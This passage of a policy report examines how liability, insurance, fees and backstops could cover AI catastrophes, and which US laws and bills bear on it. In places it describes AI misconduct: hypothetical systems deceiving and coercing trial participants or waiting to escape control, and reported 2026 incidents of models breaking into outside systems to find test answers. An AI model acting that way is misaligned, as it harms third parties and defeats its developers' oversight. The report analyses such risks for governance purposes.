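| A (caused the disaster) | $50 billion | $200 billion | $50 billion | $0 |
| B | $300 billion | $75 billion | $81.25 billion | $218.75 billion |
| C | $100 billion | $45 billion | $48.75 billion | $51.25 billion |
| D | $20 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $0 |

The victims receive the full $200 billion, four times what A could have paid. But D goes bankrupt because of a disaster it had nothing to do with.

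The damage to the industry would probably be worse than this, because a catastrophe caused by one developer would reduce the value of the others. If the disaster also halved the assets of B, C and D, the victims would still receive full compensation, but B would pay $90 billion and C and D would fail. That would leave B as the only developer, perhaps with a strong claim to a government rescue if it got into trouble.

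Capping each rival's payment would prevent this chain of bankruptcies. If no rival had to pay more than 10% of the assets it held before the disaster, B would pay $30 billion, C $10 billion and D $2 billion. The victims would collect $92 billion in total, less than half of what they were owed but $42 billion more than A could pay alone.

### Can rivals watch one another?

Friedman hopes developers would try to prevent disasters they might have to pay for. Suppose A has a 1% chance of causing the $200 billion disaster. Without a limit on payments, B's expected payment is about $810 million. If B could halve the risk by giving A a safety tool that cost $200 million to develop, B would reduce its expected payment by about $400 million. Under ordinary liability law, B would save nothing and might prefer to keep the tool to itself.

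With a 10% limit, B's expected payment falls to $300 million. Halving the risk would then save B only $150 million, so B wouldn't develop the tool alone. C and D would save another $60 million between them, so the tool would be barely worthwhile if all three shared the cost. A limit that protects rivals from bankruptcy therefore weakens their reason to help.

Friedman suggests that developers could agree on safety practices and outside audits, or form mutual insurers that give better cover to safer members, much as large American law firms insure one another. But a reckless developer such as A could refuse to take part, and its rivals would still have to pay for its disaster. The government would need to make audits compulsory, or at least charge developers more for refusing them. The auditors should also be independent, since no developer would want to show an unreleased model to a competitor.

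Cooperation of this kind could easily become collusion if developers used a safety agreement to keep prices high or set standards that a start-up couldn't meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal already, but suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to remove any doubt. An exemption could cover safety tests and incident reports but not prices. Agreements to delay a product are harder to classify, because safety may require a delay that a cartel would also want. Trout points out that federal law already protects insurers from much of antitrust law but doesn't let them organise a boycott, so a mutual insurer couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily.

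Rivals could also collude against the victims. If B, C and D might have to pay for A's disaster, they would want A to win in court. They could lend it experts and lawyers, or keep quiet about evidence that A had been careless. Friedman accepts that his rule would have little effect if courts seldom found developers liable, but the rule gives the whole industry a reason to make such findings rare.

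### Is it fair to careful developers?

Friedman's argument that safer developers would pay less depends on the formula. Computing power, model size and revenue measure how much AI a company builds and sells, not how carefully it does so. Even if D had the best safety record of the four and doubled its spending on safety research, its 20% share wouldn't fall. It might rise if the research used a lot of computing power. The old federal fee for nuclear plants had the same flaw.

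Adding audit results to the formula would help. If good results halved D's share to 10%, its first bill would fall from $30 billion to $15 billion, which D would survive. As Dubin and Rothwell found for nuclear utilities, such a discount may do more for safety than a larger total bill. But developers would also have a reason to pressure the auditors, because the audit results would have so much influence on their bills.

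Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies belong to the scheme, a design question Friedman recognises in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. If the scheme covered only the largest American developers, a foreign company could release a dangerous model without ever contributing. Including start-ups might force a small company to accept responsibility for rivals hundreds of times its size before it had earned any money.

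The developer responsible for the harm should normally lose everything it owns before its rivals pay. Friedman calls this the simplest way to limit moral hazard, but he would allow exceptions, for example if the developer were close to an important safety breakthrough. If an exception let A pay only the first $20 billion, A would keep $30 billion and its rivals would owe $180 billion instead of $150 billion. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as a loan that A must repay over time. This would restore some of A's incentive to be careful, as long as A stayed in business and earned enough to repay it.

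Shared liability could work alongside insurance and bonds. In the table, A has a $2 billion policy from outside insurers and a $1 billion catastrophe bond, which would be its share of Reti and Weil's $5 billion market. Each rival pays at most 10% of the assets it had before the disaster.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| A's insurance | $2 billion |
| A's catastrophe bond | $1 billion |
| A's own assets | $50 billion |
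| Payments from B, C and D | $42 billion |
| Victims' unpaid loss | $105 billion |

Insurers and bond investors supply only 1.5% of what the victims are owed, even though each amount far exceeds what AI developers can readily buy today. Rival developers contribute 14 times as much, but the disaster would also damage their industry. The government could promise in advance to cover part of the remaining $105 billion loss, as CSIS recommends for losses too large for private insurers.

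## Can developers be charged in advance for harm that nobody could pay for afterwards?

Even with money from insurers, investors and rival developers, the victims of the hypothetical $200 billion disaster would still be $105 billion short. A government could promise to pay the rest, but some disasters would be too large for any government to cover. Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue, so nobody would pay.

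Extinction is the extreme case of harm that nobody could pay for afterwards, but Weil also includes disasters that would stop the courts from working, or would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so 1,000 deaths would be a $10 billion loss and a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss. Insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, Weil said in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024).

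Two proposals would charge developers for risking harm too large to pay for afterwards, whether or not that harm happens. Weil would collect the money after a smaller accident that could have been far worse, while Trout would collect it before a developer trains its model.

### Weil's damages for near misses

In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into taking part. They suffer serious side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took by releasing a system whose aims it didn't control, since a more cunning system might have behaved well until it could do much more damage.

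The amount would equal the uninsurable harm that the developer should have expected when it released the system. If there was a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the loss from extinction. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, at $10 million each, that loss would be $80 quadrillion, so the developer would owe $80 billion.

Weil divides this sum among the people who sue, using a formula from his *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

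S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is one person's share of the punitive damages.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm, here $80 billion.
- CP is that person's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total for everyone the system harmed.
- EP measures how closely the person's injury is linked to the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average for all the injuries.

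Suppose the trial injured 200 people and each is owed $500,000 in ordinary compensation, or $100 million in total. Someone with a typical injury would receive 0.5% of the $80 billion, or $400 million. Someone whose injury was only half as closely linked to the uninsurable risk would receive $200 million. These would be enormous windfalls. Weil (2024) suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that part of the punitive damages go to an AI safety fund instead.

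The calculation assumes that a near miss was certain. If there was only a 10% chance of one, the developer would have expected to pay $8 billion for taking an $80 billion risk, so the court would have to award $800 billion to make up for this. Weil's formula gives that result if CT is the compensation the developer should have expected at the time of release, which would be $10 million. But he suggests that courts could measure the harm the system has actually done, which would leave the award at $80 billion.

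No developer has $800 billion in cash, so punitive damages, like ordinary ones, can exceed what a developer is able to pay. Under Weil's rule, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. The table applies this rule to the most a developer and its insurers could pay.

| Most they could pay | Largest harm covered with 10 near misses per catastrophe | Largest harm covered with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe |
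|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| $200 billion | $2 trillion | $200 trillion |

With $200 billion available, the damages could fully reflect the risk of extinction only if there were 400,000 near misses for every extinction. Such damages are much better suited to disasters that kill thousands or perhaps millions of people.

### Can a jury estimate the risk?

A jury would have to estimate the expected harm from a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil suggests that tests of the AI model could help. For each way the model might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that it was capable of doing so, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. If these chances were 1% and 1 in 10,000, the combined risk would be 1 in 1 million. Adding up the expected harm from all the ways tested would give only a minimum for N, because the tests would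 miss some.

The jury would also have to ignore hindsight and ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated at release, before anyone knew that this system would fail in a clinical trial.

Weil told Filan that juries already set dollar amounts for pain and suffering after hearing rival experts. He thinks their errors would matter little as long as they weren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. He also argues that regulators have a harder task, since they must know which precautions to require as well as how large the risk is.

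His argument about errors is weaker when a large award would bankrupt the developer. Suppose the right award is $40 billion, but half of juries would award $5 billion and the other half $75 billion, so the average is correct. A developer with $50 billion would pay either $5 billion or $50 billion, for an average of $27.5 billion. The average falls because bankruptcy limits what the developer pays when the award is too high, but doesn't increase what it pays when the award is too low.

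The economist Robin Hanson has proposed giving juries less discretion. They would count how many dangerous features on a checklist were present in an accident, and a fixed formula would raise the damages for each one. Weil considers the formula arbitrary, and he doubts that juries could answer yes or no to questions such as whether a system was improving itself. But he would welcome a formula with numbers that were easier to estimate than those in his own.

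### Constitutional limits

To award punitive damages in these cases, courts would have to drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be acceptable. In the clinical-trial example, the $80 billion award is 800 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, about 1% of what Weil's formula requires.

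Weil thinks courts are unlikely to make the change themselves. They didn't follow a similar proposal by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who wanted punitive damages to make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape being sued. A state legislature could remove the malice requirement, and Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by warning developers. But a warning wouldn't make an award of 800 times the compensation look proportionate.

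Weil concedes that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always reduce liability. He hopes that making developers pay for harm will look moderate if politicians start to consider banning some AI systems. He was still promoting the idea in a February 2026 talk (Harvard College, 2026). *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a report from Oxford, also recommends wider use of punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

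Trout objects on practical grounds that a possible punitive award, years away and hard to predict, gives a developer little guidance on which dangers to fix. The developer might find that hiring excellent lawyers is a less risky investment than making its models safer.

### When there is no near miss

The plan fails for a system that causes no trouble until it causes a catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that developers would have too little reason to prevent such a catastrophe. He told Filan that the plan can work without near misses actually happening, as long as developers expect them. But a developer that was confident its system would either behave well or escape all control would not expect any near misses.

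A developer could also prevent near misses without removing the danger. For example, it might train a model never to deceive people in clinical trials but leave its tendency to break into other computers unchanged. Weil acknowledged this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. His answer is to give heavy weight in the formula to how closely each injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that preventing unrelated injuries saves the developer little. But a developer that prevents every injury people could sue over pays no punitive damages, however dangerous its system still is.

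Events in 2026 suggest that near misses are fairly common. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to their test. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests. But according to CSIS, none of the summer's breakouts caused substantial harm. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed. Weil's plan works only if an injured person sues and wins, which may not happen after an alarming incident.

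The legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give lawsuits a smaller role, using tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disputes this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, but he too would consider requiring government approval for new models, as is required for new drugs, if near misses turned out to be unlikely.

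### Trout's fee for each training run

Charging developers in advance would not require a near miss to happen first. Weil told Filan that he favours such charges for pollution, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Two AI systems of the same size can carry very different risks, so he would rather wait until a system's failure reveals something about it. But juries under his proposal would have to estimate the risk as it stood at release, which is the same estimate needed to set a fee at release.

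Trout's proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program would work like this:

1. A government agency draws up a list of possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
2. Every year, a survey asks experts how likely each disaster is. Developers must take part if they want to train an advanced model that year.
3. A developer pays a fee for every training run above a certain amount of computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The fee reflects the experts' estimates and the agency's figures for harm.
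4. The government promises to cover the losses if a disaster happens.

No government could pay the promised compensation after human extinction. Even if everyone knew this, the fee would work as a tax on risk and could make developers safer, because they would pay it before anything went wrong. If a planned model had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction, the fee would be $8 billion (an $80 quadrillion loss divided by 10 million), and halving the risk would save the developer $4 billion. Without the fee, the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion would gain only $75,000 from halving the risk, if they considered only the value of their shares.

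The fee has to fall when a developer takes better precautions. Trout's example of a survey question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on the answer, a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one, as under the old federal fee for nuclear plants. The survey would also have to cover each developer's safeguards.

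### Paying experts to be honest

The government can't wait to see whether an estimate of 1 in 10,000 was accurate, so it needs another way to reward good answers. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the other experts will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted:

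score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean. Experts also earn a second score for predicting the other answers accurately.

Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether a model has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a certain disaster. Experts who think the chance is above that predict that 40% will say yes, while the others predict 15%. The predictions differ because people often treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. If 30 experts say yes, the average prediction for yes is about 20%, below the actual 30%, so each yes scores 0.40. The average prediction for no is about 77%, above the actual 70%, so each no scores −0.09.

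The experts don't know these results when they answer. The table shows the scores they would expect if they trusted their own predictions and knew what the other group predicted.

| Expert's real opinion | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.59 | −0.21 |
| No | −0.15 | 0.05 |

Both groups expect to do better by telling the truth, as long as they believe that most of the others will be honest too.

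But developers have a strong reason to lie. Cutting an $8 billion fee by 1% would save $80 million, so the reward for honesty would have to be huge. Trout suggests instead ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Its answers would then affect only its rivals' fees, although this would give it a reason to exaggerate their risks. Trout would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine developers heavily for colluding, and reward whistleblowers. He would ban participants from running their own polls just before the survey, because the method depends on experts using their own knowledge to predict the other answers.

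The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards experts for honest answers, even if those answers are wrong, so the fee would be too low if most experts sincerely underestimated a danger. Trout says that studies so far match the theory but that the method needs more testing.

### Using the fees for safety research

Companies tend to do too little safety research because others share the benefits, a problem that Weil says liability can't solve. Trout would spend some of the fees on adding public money to developers' own contributions, using a formula called quadratic financing:

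total funding = (√c1 + √c2 + …)²

Here c1, c2 and so on are the developers' contributions to a project. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. Public money therefore goes to research that several developers find useful, and the government doesn't have to judge each project itself. But a single developer could get the $12 million for its project by giving $1 million through each of four subsidiaries, so the government would have to check who was behind each contribution.

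Money spent on research is no longer available to pay victims. After a disaster, the government would have to borrow or raise taxes to keep its promise.

### Disagreement, lobbying and mistakes

Expert disagreement is a serious problem for the survey. Suppose nine experts put the risk of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 10 million and the tenth expert puts it at 1 in 1,000. A fee based on the average estimate would be about $1 billion, while a fee based on the median would be $1 million. Even if all ten experts answer honestly, their answers don't show which method is right, so the choice of method could matter more than any one expert's opinion.

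The survey would also miss disasters that nobody had thought to ask about. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this is the central difficulty in estimating catastrophic risks from AI. They propose a regular process in which one team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance experts estimates how likely and costly each would be. Detailed stories could also reduce exaggerated fears by showing how many unlikely steps a catastrophe would need.

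The federal terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* treats the programme as a model for AI, partly because it gives insurers information about possible losses.

Trout was more cautious in 2025. He noted that a government agency would struggle to price the risks of AI, just as insurers would, because almost all the relevant expertise is inside the industry. Neither governments nor markets foresaw the September 11 attacks or the long Covid-19 lockdowns. He now favours mandatory insurance instead.

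Developers would lobby over which disasters to include, how much harm to assume and which experts to ask. Weil says many of the state legislators he has talked to are afraid of opposing technology companies. The federal fee for large nuclear reactors is tiny and unrelated to safety. Lobbying would probably produce a fee that was too low or the same for every developer.

Either mistake could make developers less careful than they would be without the scheme. The table uses Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $50 billion in realisable assets, choosing among three sets of precautions against a $200 billion disaster. With no scheme, the developer is strictly liable and could lose all its assets. In the other rows, the government covers the entire loss in return for a fee. Each figure is the cost of the precautions plus the expected liability or the fee.

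| Rule | Basic (1% risk) | Advanced (0.5% risk) | Comprehensive (0.1% risk) | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $510 million | $300 million | $250 million | Comprehensive |
| Accurate fee | $2.01 billion | $1.05 billion | $400 million | Comprehensive |
| Fee ten times too low | $210 million | $150 million | $220 million | Advanced |
| Flat fee of $500 million | $510 million | $550 million | $700 million | Basic |

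The fee doesn't have to be very accurate. In this example, the developer still chooses the comprehensive precautions if the fee is a fifth of the correct amount. But if the fee is a tenth of the correct amount, the risk is five times as high as with no scheme, and with a flat fee it is ten times as high. A flat fee could discourage some developers from training models at all, but it gives those that go ahead no reason to take precautions.

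The government could avoid most of this danger by making the developer pay for harm with its own assets first and charging a fee only for the harm those assets couldn't cover. The $50 billion developer would then choose the comprehensive precautions even if the fee were far too low.

### The backstops that Allen and Henson propose

Other writers have proposed explicit state backstops. Gregory Allen's September 2026 report for CSIS recommends one with three layers. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. Allen takes these amounts from a report by Trout and colleagues and considers the order of payment more important than the exact figures.

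The government would pay only after an official had certified that the event was an AI catastrophe. Allen wants Congress to define in advance which failures of AI models count, how large the losses must be and who decides. He cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The two sides settled only in January 2024. AI losses could be even harder to certify, because they might be spread over thousands of businesses.

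Allen would have Congress prepare the backstop now but wait for better data on AI incidents before setting its terms. As a model, he prefers the nuclear scheme to terrorism insurance because the nuclear scheme makes the industry contribute before the government does. But his plan doesn't include a fee for the government's promise. It recommends that licensed organisations check AI systems, an idea developed by the nonprofit Fathom, which funded the report. These organisations' findings could help the government set a fee based on risk.

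Henson's nuclear-style scheme does include a pricing model, along with government oversight. Her examples, health-care software and self-driving cars, are easier to price than Trout's disasters because they may cause enough accidents for a government to learn from experience what to charge.

### Does an explicit promise cost the public more?

Allen argues that his backstop would cost the government nothing if private insurance proved sufficient. Trout argues that an explicit scheme could reduce the public's exposure, because the government would probably have to help even without one, and under the scheme companies would contribute in advance.

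The table applies these arguments to the invented $200 billion disaster. The developer has $50 billion in realisable assets and $500 million of insurance. The industry pool holds $20 billion. If the government has made no explicit promise, it is assumed to cover half of the victims' unpaid losses.

| Arrangement | Developer and insurer pay | Pool pays | Government pays | Victims' remaining loss |
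|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool, no promise | $50.5 billion | – | $74.75 billion | $74.75 billion |
| Pool, no promise | $50.5 billion | $20 billion | $64.75 billion | $64.75 billion |
| Pool and promise | $50.5 billion | $20 billion | $129.5 billion | $0 |
| Pool and promise, developer keeps its assets | $500 million | $20 billion | $179.5 billion | $0 |

The pool saves the government $10 billion, but the promise then doubles what the government pays. Victims benefit because they no longer bear any of the loss. Having both the pool and the promise would save the government money only if, with neither, it would have covered more than 87% of the unpaid losses. Letting the developer keep its assets would cost the public another $50 billion.

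A fee could make up for the extra cost. If the disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, the promise in the third row would cost the government an average of about $1.3 billion a year. A fee of that size would let taxpayers break even in the long run, though they would still have to pay $129.5 billion in the year of a disaster. If better precautions cut the risk to 0.1%, the fee should fall to about $130 million.

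Without a fee, the public would bear an expected cost of $1.3 billion a year, even in years when nothing went wrong. Allen's backstop would therefore be free only if there were no chance the government would have to pay. In 2025, Trout concluded that public compensation funds financed by flat charges create the worst moral hazard of any kind of insurance, and a promise to pay with no charge would be no better. Such a promise would probably leave taxpayers worse off than no promise, unless the government would have paid for nearly everything anyway.

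## What do current laws and bills say about how much AI developers owe?

As of December 2026, no American law sets a special cap on what an AI developer owes for a disaster, or requires it to carry insurance against one. Some states limit certain damages, such as those for pain and suffering, but these limits apply to defendants in general. Legislators have proposed both stricter liability for developers and protection from it, but few of their proposals have become law. The only enacted federal law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, deals with intimate images published without consent.

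### How far existing law reaches

The stricter rules on defective products apply to AI only if courts treat it as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed, without deciding whether the developer was liable. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court ruled that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling concerned a single app, not a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses build on.

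Harm done by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, is harder to fit into existing law. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers while doing an unrelated task, neither its developer nor its user may have intended the break-in, and nobody can sue the agent. Stanciuc also cites Weil, who fears that the law might hold nobody responsible for acts that would be criminal if a person committed them.

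The hospital could still sue the developer for negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a plaintiff won't always need access to the inside of the model to prove carelessness. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event itself. That inference is harder with a general-purpose agent, because there is much less agreement about what it should do. Eastland reports that few precedents define how careful developers must be.

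Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that the common law is flexible enough for new situations, but he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Weil also wants the law to change so that companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026).

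California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Humanoid Liability notes that the law doesn't create strict liability, so a developer can still argue that it took reasonable care.

### State penalties for breaking safety rules

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law limits penalties to $1 million for each violation of its own rules, such as failing to report an incident. Schwarcz and Wolff describe this less precisely as a $1 million limit on penalties for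 catastrophes.

A developer pays these penalties to the state for breaking a rule, even if nobody was hurt, and the amount need not match any harm. It pays damages separately to the people it harmed, and the amount normally depends on their losses. Suppose a developer fails to report an incident, and its model later causes $200 billion of harm. It could owe California $1 million for the missing report and, if a court found it negligent, $200 billion to the victims. If it then went bankrupt and closed, the unpaid penalty would rank behind the victims' claims, just as punitive damages do.

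The $1 million limit therefore doesn't cap liability, but the penalty is too small to influence a large developer by itself. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set much larger penalties. For a first violation that harmed people, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a model with $1 billion in computing costs. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, described SB 1047 as focused more on liability and the later bill more on transparency.

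Illinois has a law similar to SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported. It applies to companies that develop advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and it adds an annual outside audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law takes effect in January 2027, and its reporting and audit rules follow a year later. State officials enforce it. It gives victims no new right to sue, but those suing for negligence could use a developer's published safety plan to show that the developer had ignored its own promises.

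### Opposite rules for a disaster that kills 100 people

Illinois legislators also considered a liability shield. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. It would protect developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing power. A developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

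A developer could also satisfy the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill would stop applying if the federal government enacted overlapping rules, according to BillTrack50.

OpenAI had resisted restrictive bills before it backed this unusually permissive one, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while avoiding a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency laws should hold developers accountable rather than excuse them from liability. The bill stalled when the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

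The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, has written a model bill that would do nearly the reverse. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injuries to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
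- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The bill uses the same computing threshold as Illinois, 10^26 operations. A legislature would have to adopt it before it had any legal force.

The table shows what a developer with $50 billion in realisable assets, no insurance and no other debts would pay after a $200 billion disaster that killed more than 100 people. It assumes the developer had published the documents that Illinois would require.

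| Developer's conduct | Ordinary negligence law | Illinois SB 3444 | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $0 | $0 | $50 billion |
| Careless but not reckless | $50 billion | $0 | $50 billion |
| Reckless | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |

The Illinois bill would shield developers from liability only once the harm became severe. If a careless developer's model killed 99 people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the developer would owe $990 million, but if one more person died, it would owe nothing. A developer that ignored its own safety protocol might count as reckless and lose the shield, but the bill's synopsis includes no standard for how good the protocol has to be.

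The institute's bill counts harm over any 12-month period as well as in a single event, so a flaw that killed a few people each week could still reach the threshold. A developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would also remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. Victims could collect the full amount from any liable developer, so if a start-up modified one of Meta's models, caused a catastrophe and went bankrupt, victims might be able to collect from Meta.

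The strict-liability bill would exempt businesses that only use a frontier model. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers defective AI models more generally, and distributors and users could share liability under it. The institute warns of harm that no "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", but its summary of the strict-liability bill includes no insurance requirement. Victims of a $1 trillion disaster would still collect only what the responsible developers could pay.

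### Ball's offer of protection in return for certification

Dean Ball's 2025 proposal in Hyperdimensional would also protect developers, but they would have to do more than publish documents:

1. A government commission licenses private organisations to set safety and security standards for AI.
2. Developers can choose to be certified by one of these organisations, which audits them regularly.
3. A certified developer is protected from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models.
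4. A developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards or behaves recklessly, deceptively or with gross negligence.
5. The commission can withdraw the licence of an organisation that ignores violations.

Ball accepts that supporters of AI liability have a point, and asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of AI. His plan wouldn't protect a developer whose own agent broke into another company's systems without anyone misusing the agent, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

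Protection from misuse suits would cost victims most, relative to their losses, in disasters that the developer could afford to pay for. If a criminal used Anthropic's model to do $20 billion of damage, and a court would otherwise have held Anthropic liable, the victims would collect nothing from Anthropic under Ball's plan, even though it has enough cash to pay them in full. In the $5 trillion cyberattack that Ball later imagined, Anthropic's $200 billion in cash would cover only 4% of the damage even without the protection. To be a good bargain for victims, certification would therefore need to prevent many medium-sized disasters as well as the largest ones.

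The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make an AI developer immune from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its product to serve a client and the product made an error. In return, the developer would have to publish information about the product's limits and keep it up to date, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. An injured patient could still sue the doctor, who would usually have malpractice insurance, but might recover nothing if the doctor had reasonably trusted the product.

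A report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes three options: a "carrot" of immunity in exchange for safety measures, a "stick" of ordinary tort liability, and a "net", a fund that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was at fault (D'Souza, in *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI*). The fund could pay victims when the developer can't, but someone would have to put money into it first.

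### What Congress is considering

Politicians in Washington disagree about when AI developers should be liable. A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum opposes holding developers responsible when someone else misuses their tools. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026 that would give developers and the businesses using their systems a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. By September, Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly rejected a liability shield.

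Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7 (Targeted News Service). The draft would make developers strictly liable for harm their AI agents cause. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. That would help people like the patients of a hacked hospital, who never agreed to use the agent. Published accounts of the draft mention no liability cap or insurance requirement.

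Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose a narrower rule for hacking by AI agents in their AI Agent Accountability Act. Roll Call reported that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and that both could face criminal penalties for hacking. Stanciuc describes a lower bar for developers, who would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The difference could decide many cases, because a developer who was careless but not reckless might be liable only under the lower bar.

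Accounts also differ on whether the Hawley-Murphy bill has been introduced. On October 1, Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had already done so. A week later, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

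The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Hawley introduced with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin in 2025, is broader. It covers physical injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about its product, and strictly liable for a product that is defective and unreasonably dangerous. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could all sue. The bill doesn't cap liability, and it would stop developers from using contracts to limit it unreasonably.

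Congress has passed none of these bills, and any that it doesn't pass will lapse when its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

### Anthropic's $1 billion threshold

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The $1 billion threshold does not cap the developer's liability.

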